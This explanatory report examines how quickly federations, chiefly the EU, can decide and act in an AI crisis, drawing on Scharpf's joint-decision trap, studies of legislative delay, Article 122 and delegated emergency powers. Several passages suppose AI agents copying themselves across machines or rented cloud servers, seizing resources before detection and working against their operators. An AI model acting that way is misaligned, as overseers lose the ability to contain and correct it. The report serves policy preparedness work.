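# How quickly federations can respond to an AI crisis

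## What a federation must do in an AI crisis, and how much time it has

A federation is a political system in which a central government and the governments of its members both hold real power, as in the United States and Germany. The European Union (EU) is legally a union of 27 countries based on treaties between them, not a federation. But its central institutions make binding law and its national governments have a large say in that law, so it faces the same difficulty as a federal state in an emergency. The government that sees the danger may lack the power to act or the staff to do the work. The term *multi-level federation* covers both the EU and federal states.

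Artificial intelligence (AI) puts particular strain on this arrangement because the most capable systems belong to a few private companies, people use them across borders, and some of the harm they could do would spread in hours. A federation's ability to respond in time depends on how it divides power and how fast the harm grows.

### Separated and shared powers

*The Joint-Decision Trap* (Scharpf, 1988) contrasts an American and a German model of federalism. In the American model, federal and state powers are separate. Voters elect the President and both houses of Congress directly, and the federal government can use its own officials anywhere in the country. It doesn't need any state's permission to do its job, and the states govern in their own right.

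In the German model, the federal government shares power with the Länder (the German states). Voters elect only one house of the federal parliament. The other, the Bundesrat, represents the Länder governments, and in practice all important federal legislation needed a majority there too. The federal government then had to rely on Länder officials to carry out most of it.

Scharpf put the European Community, the EU's forerunner, close to the German model, but with an even weaker centre. National ministers in the Council decided important matters unanimously, so every government had a veto, and the Community had no regional or local offices of its own. Much of this still holds, but governments have given up many vetoes, and the Council now usually decides by qualified majority, which requires 55% of member states (15 of 27) representing 65% of the population. The European Commission, the EU's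 executive, also has some powers of its own. Its AI Office, for example, supervises general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. It therefore makes more sense to classify each power as separated or shared than to classify whole polities that way.

The American division of powers currently suits AI quite well. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) noted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that California and New York had both legislated on the most advanced models while the country still had no comprehensive federal AI law, and that state laws of this kind generally stand unless Congress overrides them. Neither state had to wait for Washington or for the other. However, a state's measure may stop at the state line or contradict its neighbour's. Shared powers have roughly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. One decision covers everybody, but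 it can arrive late or be watered down. In the worst case, which Scharpf calls the joint-decision trap, a shared system gives poor results and its members will not agree to change it.

### Three speeds of crisis

Scholars have no settled definition of a crisis or an emergency in the EU, according to *EU Crises and Emergencies* (2025), Bellenghi, Bosse and colleagues' record of a workshop of lawyers and political scientists at Maastricht University. An *AI crisis* is an event in which an AI system causes, or is about to cause, serious harm that spreads faster than ordinary rule-making can follow. *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (2026), published on the Australian security-policy site The Strategist, leaves out speed and covers any threat to public safety or national security that involves a frontier AI system, whether the cause is misuse, loss of human control or an unforeseen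 failure. Its list of causes is reasonable, but a useful definition has to include speed, because a federation's need for many consents becomes a problem only when there is too little time to get them.

The fastest crises would unfold in hours or days. An AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own by operating software) could copy itself from machine to machine, or attackers could use AI to exploit one flaw across many networks at once. The obvious precedent is WannaCry, a ransomware program that did not involve AI and that locked files so attackers could demand payment. In May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, according to a case study by the London policy institute Chatham House. An independent researcher stopped the spread that evening by buying an internet domain name, without a decision by any government.

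Other crises build up over weeks without anyone in authority noticing. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) tested ten incidents against a set of criteria for raising the alarm internationally. In one of them, thousands of unconnected users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 images an hour. One such image might rate two or three on a five-point severity scale, while all of them together rate four or five, so a rule that assesses each event separately will miss the crisis. Computer intrusions can also go unnoticed for weeks. The median time before detection was 14 days in 2025, up from 11 the year before, according to *M-Trends 2026*, the security firm Mandiant's annual review of the breaches it investigates. For espionage and for North Korean operatives working as IT staff, the median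 was 122 days, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

A crisis can change speed partway through. An intruder may sit in a network for two weeks, then pass the access to a partner faster than defenders can read the alert.

In the slowest kind of crisis, a dangerous capability, such as real help with building a biological weapon, starts in one company's model and becomes available to everyone over months. A federation may get advance notice. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI commits companies that follow it to estimate when they will build models above their highest current tier of risk, and Zhang and colleagues see this as a way for authorities to plan ahead. But the time to contain the capability ends abruptly once a developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, because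 anyone can then download them and no government can recall the copies.

### Five stages, and who controls them

Plans for AI emergencies mostly borrow a sequence from computer security: detect, verify, respond, recover. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) applies it to cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control. The sequence suits an organisation whose own staff carry out all four steps. In a federation, different bodies are responsible for different steps, and handovers between them cause delays. It helps to split *response time*, the time from the start of an incident to the moment a measure takes effect, into five stages.

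| Stage | What has to happen | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Someone sees that an AI system is causing harm or soon will | The developer |
| Reporting | The news reaches a public authority | The developer, within legal time limits |
| Deciding | Someone with legal power chooses a measure | One level alone where powers are separate; the governments together where they share power, unless they have delegated the choice to a central authority |
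| Acting | An authority issues the order | A central authority or a national one |
| Carrying out | The measure changes what systems actually do | The developer, hosting companies and national authorities |

Governments have little control over the start of this chain. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues point out in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) that private companies control most of the relevant data on what AI systems can do and how they fail. Gomez and colleagues add that developers see nearly all the early signs but have the least institutional incentive to report them. However, intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors uncovered a cluster of Russian influence campaigns that relied on generative AI, and according to Gomez and colleagues, even full access to every developer's data would not have revealed the pattern.

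Legal time limits for reporting incidents vary widely. Zhang and colleagues list two days under the EU code for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. California requires a report within 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York allows 72 hours for safety incidents. None of these limits covers the time before the company notices the incident. More seriously, both the EU's AI Act and the Californian law mostly require a report only after harm has occurred. Gomez and colleagues observe that under California's law, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical incident only if death, injury or property damage follows. A developer that sees the theft would not see this harm, because it happens elsewhere.

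The federal structure matters most at the deciding stage. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, imagine an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Before anyone can stop it, a government needs to know which agency is responsible, whom that agency must consult and what legal powers it has over the cloud companies. These questions are hard for a single state, and in the EU each has an answer at both the EU and national levels. Existing plans for cyberattacks don't necessarily settle them. The Strategist's article explains that Australia defines a cyber incident as a breach of the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or data, so a model that coaches someone through making a weapon wouldn't count as one. In its historical cases, Chatham House found that decisions came quickly where everyone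 accepted who was in charge, and that responses fragmented or stalled where they didn't.

Once a federation decides to act, it has fairly few possible orders to choose from. The Strategist lists restricting access to a model, pausing a service, rolling it back to an earlier version, isolating the affected systems, and working through the companies that supply computing power. How long an order takes to carry out depends on where the system runs. If it runs only on its developer's servers, one company can switch it off everywhere at once, so the number of member states hardly matters. If copies are running on machines in twenty countries, the EU depends on national administrations, as Scharpf found it did in 1988.

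### How quick is quick enough

A response is quick enough if it takes effect before the harm becomes too large or too hard to reverse. Harm can become hard to reverse while it still looks small. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* gives the clearest example, warning that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* (2026) applies the same reasoning across borders, where raising the alarm is useful only while joint containment can still work. Gomez and colleagues break reversibility into four steps: whether anyone can contain the problem, whether people can regain control of the system, whether engineers can restore what it damaged, and whether society can go back to how it was. A stolen password causes no lasting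 failure at any step, but instructions for a pathogen can't be contained once they circulate freely.

For the size of the harm, some arithmetic is useful. If harm doubles every d days, then over a delay of D days it grows by a factor of

2^(D/d)

If harm doubles every three days, it doubles four times during a 12-day delay and ends up 16 times as large. The same delay would multiply the harm by 4,096 if it doubled daily, and by only about 1.3 if it doubled monthly. How many days count as a fast response therefore depends on how quickly the harm is growing.

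The delays of the five stages add up, so their growth factors multiply, and a day's delay has the same effect on the total at any stage. If harm doubles every three days, each day saved cuts the final harm by about a fifth, whether a company notices sooner or ministers agree sooner. Using Mandiant's figures, harm that goes unnoticed for 14 days grows to about 25 times its initial level, compared with 13 times for the previous year's 11 days. Harm also grows during the time allowed for reporting, by about a quarter in 24 hours, while it doubles in 72 hours and slightly more than triples in five days.

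The reporting limits don't matter for an attack that spreads as fast as WannaCry. Going from one computer to 200,000 in a day takes between 17 and 18 doublings, or about one every 80 minutes. Two days at that rate would produce more infections than there are computers in the world, so the formula stops working as targets run out and growth slows. The formula also doesn't work for harm that arrives in one step, such as the publication of a model's weights. In that case, the only thing to measure is whether the response came before the step.

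### The cost of a false alarm

A fast response can do harm when the alarm is false or the measure is much broader than the threat. During WannaCry, some British hospital trusts shut down their own computers as a precaution because central advice had not reached them early enough. Gruetzemacher's most drastic options include cutting off power and other critical infrastructure, which could endanger people on life support.

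A simple model shows how the two costs trade off. Suppose officials put the probability that an alarm is real at p. They can impose a measure now, at a cost C to everyone who relies on the system, or spend D days checking first. If the alarm is false, checking saves C. If it is real, the harm meanwhile grows from H to H × 2^(D/d). Acting at once is the better bet when

p × H × (2^(D/d) − 1) > (1 − p) × C

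Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the alarm is real, and the harm doubles every three days. If checking takes three days, officials should check first unless the harm is already more than nine times the cost of the measure. If checking takes 12 days, the threshold drops to six-tenths of the cost. So a federation that is slow to verify has to act on weaker evidence and will impose more measures it later regrets. The model favors waiting, because it assumes that the harm is still reversible when the check ends.

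The other way to improve the odds is to make C small. For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends *circuit-breakers*, automatic cut-offs that are prepared in advance and quick to reset, like the halts that stop trading on a falling stock exchange. Some accidents may move faster than people can make decisions, and an automatic cut-off may then be the only response that comes in time. He doesn't think circuit-breakers suit an AI system that is actively working against its operators, and in that case he wants deliberate, authorised escalation.

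Speed and quality therefore need separate tests. Mengesha and colleagues do something similar when they rate what governments could do in a crisis. They first ask whether a government could use a capability in time, and only then score how well it would work and how much damage it would do to others. In their small pilot, which covered 13 of 65 capabilities with at most two ratings each, raters usually judged that a government could not use the capability in time unless it had prepared beforehand. A timely measure can also fail. If officials lift a containment order before they have removed the threat, they will face the same threat again, and a ban in one member state may simply move the activity to a neighboring one.

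The cost of a false alarm may also continue after officials discover the mistake. Frazier (2026), in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, warns that fear of AI catastrophe could make emergency powers normal among American state and federal officials before any real emergency occurs. The Maastricht workshop described a similar pattern in the EU's handling of the euro crisis and COVID-19, where governments' hasty measures had lasting, sometimes almost permanent, effects. If emergency measures usually have such lasting effects, C in the formula is larger than it first appears, and it is largest for powers with no end date.

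## The joint-decision trap: why shared power is slow to decide

Of the five stages of a response, shared power slows deciding the most, because the centre has to win the consent of other governments before it can act. Scharpf gave the best-known account of this problem when he tried to explain why the European Community kept disappointing its supporters but never fell apart. He drew his explanation from West Germany, where he and his colleagues had studied programmes that the federal government and the Länder ran together.

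### The German joint tasks of 1969

In the mid-1960s, educated opinion in West Germany held that the Länder were too small or too poor for some of their responsibilities. Fewer young people went on to secondary school and university than in other modern countries. Poorer Länder struggled to pay for urban railways and farm modernisation, and Länder competed for new factories with ever larger subsidies. The constitution left these matters mainly to the Länder, and changing it took a two-thirds majority in both houses of the federal parliament, including the Bundesrat, where the Land governments vote. The reform of 1969 was therefore close to a treaty between governments. It made university building, regional industrial policy and farm modernisation *joint tasks*, which the federal government and all the Länder planned and paid for together.

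Regional industrial policy was at first the best run of the three. The governments agreed on economic criteria for subsidies and used econometric analysis to choose the areas that would get them. Most of these areas were along the country's eastern border or in regions with little industry. The recession after 1974 hit some of the old industrial regions hardest. They had been too prosperous to qualify for help, but their unemployment rates soon exceeded those of many rural areas that did qualify.

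By the programme's own logic, subsidies should have moved to other regions, but the governments that already received them would have lost out and didn't agree to the change. At most, they acquiesced when the federal government temporarily offered extra money to some regions that depended on carmaking. Similar additions followed for the Saar, for steel regions generally and for Bremen, where both steel and shipbuilding were declining. The old subsidies continued alongside the new ones, the programmes contradicted each other, and regions went back to bidding against each other for mobile firms, which the governments had set up the joint task to prevent. Germany did respond to the recession, but it could only add money, because nobody could take subsidies away from the governments that already received them.

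### Two conditions and a default

Scharpf argued that results like these occur because member governments take part directly in central decisions and must agree unanimously or nearly so.

Direct participation matters because governments have interests of their own. The Länder governments in the Bundesrat care about their budgets, powers and administrative routines as well as their voters. In such a system, the central government can't act first and look for support afterwards.

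Governments that take part directly in joint decisions tend to seek unanimity even where the law doesn't require it. German ministries worked by near-unanimity in programmes that legally allowed majority decisions. Länder that would have gained by siding with the federal government held back as long as several others objected. Scharpf thought this was rational for cautious governments that meet repeatedly in a small group, since each can expect to be in the minority some day. He therefore doubted that the Single European Act, the 1986 treaty reform that provided for more majority voting, would change much. He allowed that the habit might not develop among a very large number of governments. The Community had 12 members when he wrote and the EU now has 27, so by his argument majority voting could work better today.

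How much harm unanimity does depends on the *default condition*, which is what happens if governments fail to agree. Scharpf took this idea from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom. When governments first consider a common policy, the default is that each carries on alone, so they sign up only if they expect to gain. Once the policy exists, the default is that it continues, so a single government that still likes it can keep it in force, however much circumstances have changed.

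The Community's agricultural policy shows how expensive this can become. France wanted to sell its farm products across the common market, and Germany wanted to protect its farmers' high prices. As a compromise, the Community opened the market and promised to buy whatever farmers couldn't sell, at prices far above those on the world market. Farmers produced growing surpluses, and by 1984 the policy cost 16.5 billion ECU (the Community's unit of account), about 65% of its spending. Governments didn't agree on milk quotas until that year, when the policy was close to bankruptcy and Britain was threatening to leave.

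The default is harsher where the centre has taken over a whole field, as it must to regulate a common market. Member governments may then lose the right to act alone even if they have never agreed on a common policy. This is probably the most important part of the theory for an AI crisis, because a veto in Brussels leaves a patchy response if national authorities can legally restrict a dangerous model on their own territory, and no response at all if they can't.

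### Bargaining and problem-solving

Governments that need each other's consent can still make good decisions, and Scharpf thought this depended largely on how they negotiate. In *bargaining*, each government pursues its own interest and signs only if it does at least as well as it would without a deal. In *problem-solving*, governments share a goal and argue about how to reach it separately from who pays. In *confrontation*, one side tries to force the other, which makes little sense for a government that needs its opponents' votes but suits one that is happy with things as they are.

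Bargaining is more durable because it doesn't require trust. It can settle many conflicts, since the winners can compensate the losers with money or with concessions on another issue. Scharpf identified three situations in which this fails: when the loss can't be valued in money, as with sovereignty; when nobody knows who will lose or how much; and when everyone is worse off and each government focuses on losing less than its neighbours.

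An order to shut down a widely used AI system could easily combine all three. Governments would be giving up some control over their own territory, without knowing whose hospitals or firms would suffer most, to limit a harm that leaves everybody worse off. Preventive action faces a further difficulty because the costs of a good proposal are often certain and easy to identify, while its benefits are spread out and uncertain. Scharpf credited this point to the political scientist Paul Taylor.

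A visible emergency may make agreement easier, however, because problem-solving needs some sense of common identity or common vulnerability. Scharpf cited research by Peter Katzenstein suggesting that small European states find consensus more easily than large ones because they feel vulnerable. If so, governments should agree more readily after a disaster than before one, when agreement could still help prevent it.

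### Why nobody changes the system

The governments could in principle escape this trap by changing the rules. Scharpf argued that they don't because the existing rules are a *local optimum* for everyone with the power to change them. Any small change would leave those governments worse off, even though a very different set of rules might be better for them.

In the 1970s, the German federal government needed the Länder to cooperate in fighting unemployment and inflation. The Länder never refused outright, since that might have turned their veto into a political issue. Instead they offered compromises, usually in exchange for more money or more control over later decisions. The federal share of tax revenue fell from 53% in 1970 to 48% in 1983, with no matching fall in federal responsibilities. Each deal made sense under the pressure of the moment but weakened the federal government's position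 in the next negotiation.

In the European Community, the governments most reluctant to integrate would rather accept policies they disliked than a weaker veto. Each programme gave money and access to the officials, interest groups and specialist ministers around it. Voters had trouble knowing whom to blame.

Urgency strengthens whoever can withhold consent, so a crisis may well produce a quick fix in return for more rights of consent, which leaves the federation in a worse position for the next crisis. Scharpf thought outside intervention could break the trap, as could performance so bad that even the main beneficiaries gave up on the system. A moderate crisis would probably make the trap worse, while a very severe one might break it.

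### What Scharpf changed in 2006

In *The Joint-Decision Trap Revisited* (2006), Scharpf kept his central claim that decisions which depend on broad agreement among governments tend to turn out badly, and that such systems resist reform. But he accepted that he had described only one of the ways the EU makes policy and had neglected the hierarchical route, in which central institutions decide without asking the governments. The Court of Justice interprets the treaties, and its rulings bind governments that never agreed to them. The European Central Bank also sets interest rates for the euro area without their approval.

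Governments that dislike a ruling based on the treaties can overturn it only by amending the treaties, which requires every member state's consent. The need for consent that slows governments down therefore also shields the Court from correction. Delegating emergency decisions to a central authority would similarly make them faster, but mistakes could be hard to undo if that required everyone's consent. This is a serious drawback because some alarms will be false.

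### From poor decisions to slow ones

Scharpf's theory is about the quality of decisions and the survival of bad rules. He did not measure delay, and governments can agree on a poor compromise quickly. He expected strong pressure to reach some agreement wherever members can neither leave nor act alone. Showing that the joint-decision trap also slows a response therefore requires a further argument.

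*Institutional Reform and Decision-Making Efficiency in the European Union* (Schulz and König 2000) uses the term *gridlock interval* for the range of existing laws that governments cannot agree to change. If seven governments are numbered by how strict a law they want, government 1 wants the loosest and government 7 the strictest. Under unanimity, any law between the wishes of governments 1 and 7 is stuck, because changing it would make one of them worse off. If five votes are enough, only laws between the wishes of governments 3 and 5 are stuck.

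In the simple model, a law either changes at once or never does. Real governments respond to gridlock by offering each other side payments and linking issues, and these deals take time to strike. A wider gridlock interval should therefore mean slower decisions. This last step was proposed as a conjecture, but it is plausible, and both its proponents and other researchers have tested it on decades of European laws.

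### How long European laws took

Golub's *In the Shadow of the Vote?* (1999) measures the days between proposal and adoption for directives, which are European laws that set a goal and let each country choose the means. It covers 1,262 proposals from 1974 to 1995. By the end of 1996, the Council had adopted 1,006, the Commission had withdrawn 121, and 135 were still waiting.

Golub found that the median time to adoption fell from 1,177 days to 236 between 1974 and 1978, and that it rose somewhat in the years after 1987 and sharply in the 1990s. This contradicts what most scholars then believed, which fits Scharpf's theory well. They thought ministers had avoided votes for 20 years, even where the treaty allowed them, after France insisted in 1966 on a veto over its vital interests, in what became known as the Luxembourg Compromise. In their view, decisions got moving again only when the Single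 European Act came into force in 1987.

To separate the possible causes, Golub used event history analysis, a statistical method for studying how long things take that can include cases still in progress. He found that from 1974 to 1979, proposals subject to majority voting took 74% less time than proposals that needed unanimity. Majority voting could have had this effect even when ministers didn't vote, because a government that knows it could lose a vote has a reason to settle early.

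This advantage shrank after Margaret Thatcher became British prime minister in 1979 and began a long fight over the Community's budget. From then on, delays grew by 38% under unanimity and by 362% under majority voting, which left majority voting only 13% faster. The European Parliament's growing role also slowed decisions. Giving it a second reading lengthened the process by 147%, and giving it a veto lengthened it by 174%. The entry of Greece, Spain and Portugal made no measurable difference. After the Maastricht Treaty took effect in 1993, majority decisions slowed by a further 91%. The statistical evidence for this change is weak, but Golub suspected that governments had returned to an informal veto culture, much as Scharpf would have predicted.

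Voting rules explained part of the delay, but Golub's model left much of the variation unexplained. His comparison is also open to question because a law's subject determines its voting rule. Governments may have kept unanimity for the subjects they cared about most, and laws on those subjects would have taken longer under any rule. Golub replied that an earlier study ranking proposals by importance had found plenty of important ones in the 1970s, but he considered importance too subjective to measure and didn't control for it.

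The replies mostly concerned his choice of laws. Schulz and König pointed out that directives made up less than a fifth of EU legislation. They analysed all binding laws the Commission proposed between 1984 and 1994 and found the same two main effects, with majority voting shortening the process and Parliament's involvement lengthening it. Their result counts against Scharpf's doubts about majority voting, and it is stronger because it comes from a different set of laws.

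The details are much less certain. König (2008), in *Analysing the Process of EU Legislative Decision-Making*, showed that ministers had to discuss 362 regulations but only 129 directives between mid-1987 and late 1993, so directives were not the only controversial laws. He also objected that the "Thatcher effect" is only a label for a period in which many other things happened, since Golub had not measured what governments wanted. He noted that three effects had changed direction when Golub repeated his study in 2002 with more directives and a different method. Golub (2007), in *Survival Analysis and European Union Decision-making*, found serious flaws in all four existing studies of this type. After another reanalysis, he concluded that majority voting and enlargement had sped up decisions, while Parliament's new powers and extreme disagreement among the decision-makers had slowed them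 down. The estimated effect of enlargement therefore changed from none to faster decisions, while the findings on majority voting and Parliament held up.

All these durations are for ordinary laws, and ministers might go much faster if they had to. Even the best median, 236 days, would be far too slow for harm that spreads in hours. The most recent evidence suggests that ministers do go faster in a crisis, but only to a limited extent. *In the shadow of the European Council* (Bressanelli, Koop and Reh, 2026) covers 2,139 proposed laws that needed the agreement of both the Council and Parliament between 1999 and 2024. Those that passed took 639 days on average. The paper counts a proposal as crisis-related if the Commission presented it as a response to one of seven crises, such as the euro crisis, the pandemic or Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In any given month, such a proposal was nearly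 80% more likely to pass than a comparable proposal unrelated to a crisis.

Laws that national leaders named as priorities at their summits tended to move faster in their first year and a half, but the effect was no stronger for crisis laws. Pressure from the top therefore doesn't seem to explain why crisis laws moved faster. Bressanelli and colleagues suggest that everyone involved already felt the urgency, which is close to the shared vulnerability that Scharpf thought problem-solving needed. Still, two packages of euro-crisis budget rules took 405 and 545 days. The study leaves out emergency measures that the Council can adopt without a vote of Parliament, so it shows how far urgency alone can speed up the normal procedure.

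### Two illustrations of many consents

Needing many consents can cause trouble even when every government is willing to cooperate. Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky made this point in *Implementation* (1973), their study of a federal job-creation programme in Oakland, California. They counted 70 *clearances*, or separate agreements that the programme needed. Even if each had a 99% chance of success, the chance of getting all 70 would be slightly less than half.

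The same calculation works for the EU's 27 governments. As an illustration, suppose that each one agrees to an emergency measure with a probability of 0.95, independently of the others. The chance that all of them agree is

0.95^27 ≈ 0.25

A proposal that each government is very likely to support would therefore fail three times out of four under unanimity, but almost never if 15 consents were enough. The gap is larger for a more controversial measure. If each government has a 0.7 probability of agreeing, at least 15 agree about 96% of the time, and all 27 agree about once in 15,000 attempts.

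A second illustration concerns time. Suppose that every government will eventually agree, and that each takes three days on average to do so. Suppose also that the waiting times are independent and exponentially distributed, which means that a government that hasn't answered yet is equally likely to answer in the next hour however long it has already taken. With 27 answers outstanding, the first arrives after 3/27 of a day on average, the next after another 3/26, and so on. The average wait for the last one is

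3 × (1/27 + 1/26 + … + 1/2 + 1) ≈ 11.7 days

The 15th consent arrives after about 2.4 days, because the sum then stops at 1/13. The last three consents take up five and a half days of the full wait. If harm doubles every three days, waiting for all 27 governments instead of 15 allows about three more doublings.

The least realistic assumption in both illustrations is that governments decide independently. Governments read the same reports and watch what their neighbours do. If they always made the same decision, they would all agree 95% of the time, and unanimity would be no harder to reach than one government's consent. But their reactions to each other can also make unanimity harder. The last government to consent knows that the others are waiting and can ask for something in return, so the others' agreement may make its own less likely. Refusals are also rarely final, because governments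 usually come back with an amended text, so some of the failures in the first illustration would be delays instead.

Governments' waiting times are also linked. Ministers who meet in one room can all agree within the same hour, so the main delay is getting them there with instructions from home. If they are all waiting for the same technical assessment, the delay is the same under either voting rule. And a government that has to consult its parliament first can't answer in the first few hours, whereas the exponential model gives any government that hasn't yet answered the same chance of doing so in every hour.

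The figure of 2.4 days is also too low for a qualified majority, because it ignores the 65% population threshold. The 15 smallest members have only about a seventh of the EU's population. On the same assumptions, the share of the population behind the measure reaches 65% on average after about 3.1 days, so the population rule will usually determine how long the decision takes. Germany has nearly a fifth of the EU's population, and whether it answers on the first day or the sixth matters more than when the ten smallest states answer, even taken together.

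## Ways out of the trap in an emergency

An exit is a way to make a decision without needing everyone's consent. In *The EU's Decision Traps*, Falkner (2011) compared EU policies from farming and taxation to energy and foreign affairs to find out why some advanced quickly while others stayed blocked. The book examines four exits. A central institution can impose a decision. The Commission can base its proposal on a treaty article with an easier voting rule, which is known as a treaty-base game. Someone can take the question to another forum. Negotiators who have worked together for years may come to see a problem the same way.

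Falkner concludes that these exits are often unavailable when a problem becomes pressing, because most of them lie outside politicians' immediate reach. Governments cannot create an independent central bank or build up years of trust in a weekend. Whether an exit is useful in an emergency therefore depends largely on what they have set up beforehand.

### Majority voting

Majority voting is the most direct way out of the trap, since the Council no longer has to wait for its most reluctant members. Wagner (2003) argued that in a foreign-policy crisis it helps more than giving power to central EU institutions, because governments under time pressure mainly want to act together. Once they agree, none has a reason to defect, so no central body has to enforce the agreement. An AI crisis may be different, because a government whose hospitals depend on a banned system would gain by quietly letting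 them keep using it.

The EU can use majority voting in an emergency only if its treaties already allow it on that subject, since moving a subject out of unanimity takes every government's consent. The bigger weakness is that outvoted governments may not carry out the decision. In September 2015 the Council outvoted four governments and decided to share out 120,000 asylum seekers among member states. Hungary never took any, and the Court of Justice did not rule against it until April 2020. The political scientist Tanja Boerzel blames such failures on the nationalists who came to dominate public argument about the EU. In an AI crisis, such a failure would matter most if copies of the system were running on machines in an outvoted country.

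### Article 122

The main route to a majority vote in an emergency is Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Mańko (2025) explains in *Legal bases in Article 122 TFEU* that the article contains two separate powers. Paragraph 1 lets the Council adopt "measures appropriate to the economic situation" in a spirit of solidarity, for example when energy runs short. Paragraph 2 lets it grant EU money to a member state in difficulty because of a natural disaster or an exceptional event beyond its control.

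The procedure is short. The Commission makes a proposal and the Council adopts it by qualified majority. Parliament has no vote. The Council's president must inform Parliament about financial assistance, but only after the decision, and doesn't have to inform it about measures under paragraph 1. Governments can't start the procedure themselves, so it depends on the Commission being willing to act.

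The 1957 version of Article 122 required unanimity. Now that a majority is enough, the Council uses it more and more. Kreilinger (2025), in *Article 122 TFEU*, counts five regulations between 2010 and 2022, including the pandemic recovery fund; six in 2022 and 2023, mostly about energy; and two in 2025. One of the 2025 regulations, SAFE, a €150 billion loan scheme for buying weapons, took 69 days from proposal to adoption, about a ninth of the average for ordinary laws.

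The other directly bypassed a veto. The EU froze the Russian central bank's assets, worth up to €210 billion, after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, and all 27 governments had to agree to renew the freeze every six months. Hungary had threatened to refuse. On 12 December 2025 the Council adopted a new freeze under paragraph 1, with Hungary and Slovakia voting against. It voted in writing, so the measure passed as soon as enough governments had replied in favour. This took less than ten days from the Commission's proposal, although the dispute over renewals was already years old.

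Lawyers disagree about how broadly paragraph 1 applies. It doesn't mention an emergency, but the Council's legal service argued in 2020 that the whole article exists for emergencies and that measures must be economic in nature. Mańko contrasts this with a 2023 study for Parliament in which Merijn Chamon warned against reading a crisis requirement into paragraph 1. The head of the Commission's legal service, writing in a personal capacity, would also allow measures that are not economic in themselves if they have significant economic consequences.

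These differences matter for AI. An order to disconnect a system that is disrupting payments or power grids would probably satisfy everyone. An order to withdraw a model because it could help someone make a pathogen is harder to justify. The Council would have to cite the economic damage an outbreak would cause, and its own lawyers might not accept that argument.

The Council's lawyers also insist that Article 122 measures must be temporary, citing the Court's rulings on older versions of the article. Yet the Council has used it for two permanent frameworks, on emergency support in 2016 and on medical supplies in 2022. Defenders reply that the powers in these frameworks can be used only during a particular emergency. By that reasoning, the Council could adopt a framework for AI emergencies in advance, and ministers would only have to activate it when one occurred.

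The asset freeze tests a further limit, because asset freezes are normally foreign-policy sanctions, which require unanimity. Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025), by Til Leichsenring and Julia Popp, argues that the Council disguised foreign policy as economic policy and broke the treaties. They concede that the governments willing to support Ukraine had no realistic alternative. A reader replied that the Court has allowed measures with foreign-policy aims under other treaty articles. Leichsenring and Popp agreed but said that a measure's main purpose is decisive.

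An Article 122 measure has the same rank as ordinary legislation, so judges can't strike it down for departing from an existing law such as the AI Act. They can annul it if the Council chose the wrong treaty article. Parliament sued over SAFE in August 2025, according to a Council of the European Union note, but asked the judges to keep the scheme running until they ruled. Hungary challenged the freeze on Russian assets in court, according to a 2026 document on the Austrian Parliament's website, and so did the Russian central bank, according to JURIST's *Bank of Russia challenges European Commission over frozen assets*. Such lawsuits needn't delay a measure, but a late annulment can be costly. The frozen assets, for example, secure a €90 billion loan to Ukraine.

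Governments also have political reasons to use the article sparingly. Belgium, Italy, Bulgaria and Malta reportedly put on record that the freeze should not become a precedent. Kreilinger warns that outvoted governments may retaliate with vetoes where decisions still require unanimity. When the Ukraine loan came up days later, the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, argued that Article 122 allowed the Council to approve it by majority, but governments chose more conventional treaty articles, as Völkerrechtsblog's *Courageous or Naïve about the Reparations Loan for Ukraine?* (2026) explains.

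### Power delegated in advance

Lawmakers can avoid a vote during the crisis by deciding beforehand who will act and under what conditions. The EU's financial markets regulator, ESMA, can restrict short selling (betting on falling prices) if it finds a threat to financial stability that national authorities haven't dealt with. Britain challenged this power, and the Court upheld it in 2014, partly because the law sets precise conditions for its use. The AI Office's authority over general-purpose models is also delegated.

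The EU can complete the whole procedure for a failing bank in one night. On 6 June 2017 the European Central Bank (ECB) declared that the Spanish bank Banco Popular was failing. By the next morning the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency for failing banks, had sold it to Santander for one euro. The Council and the Commission have 24 hours to object to the Board's plans.

Delegation is therefore the fastest way out when lawmakers foresaw the kind of crisis, but the law that grants the power takes as long to pass as any other. Unlike an Article 122 measure, an order under a delegated power must also stay within that law. An authority with good evidence and enough staff may still find that the incident doesn't meet the legal definition.

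### The central bank and the courts

The ECB doesn't need governments' approval because the treaties guarantee its independence and its Governing Council decides by majority. In July 2012, when investors doubted that the euro would survive, its president, Mario Draghi, promised to do "whatever it takes" to preserve it. In September the bank announced a programme to buy the bonds of governments in trouble. Borrowing costs fell, and the bank never had to buy any bonds under the programme. The head of the German central bank opposed the plan but couldn't veto it.

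This exit worked because the ECB could already create unlimited money, which was what the crisis called for. No EU institution has comparable control over AI systems or the computers they run on. Courts are usually slower because someone has to bring a case, but judges can issue temporary orders. In July 2017 the Commission asked the Court of Justice to stop Poland logging in the Białowieża Forest, and the Court issued a temporary order a week later. Poland kept felling trees, and in November the Court threatened it with fines of at least €100,000 a day.

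### Treaties outside the EU, and smaller groups

If one government blocks an agreement inside the EU, the others can sign a separate treaty. After Britain refused a change to the EU treaties in December 2011, 25 governments signed a pact on budget discipline the following March. Only 12 euro countries had to ratify it before it took effect, so no single parliament could hold it up, but it still didn't apply until January 2013.

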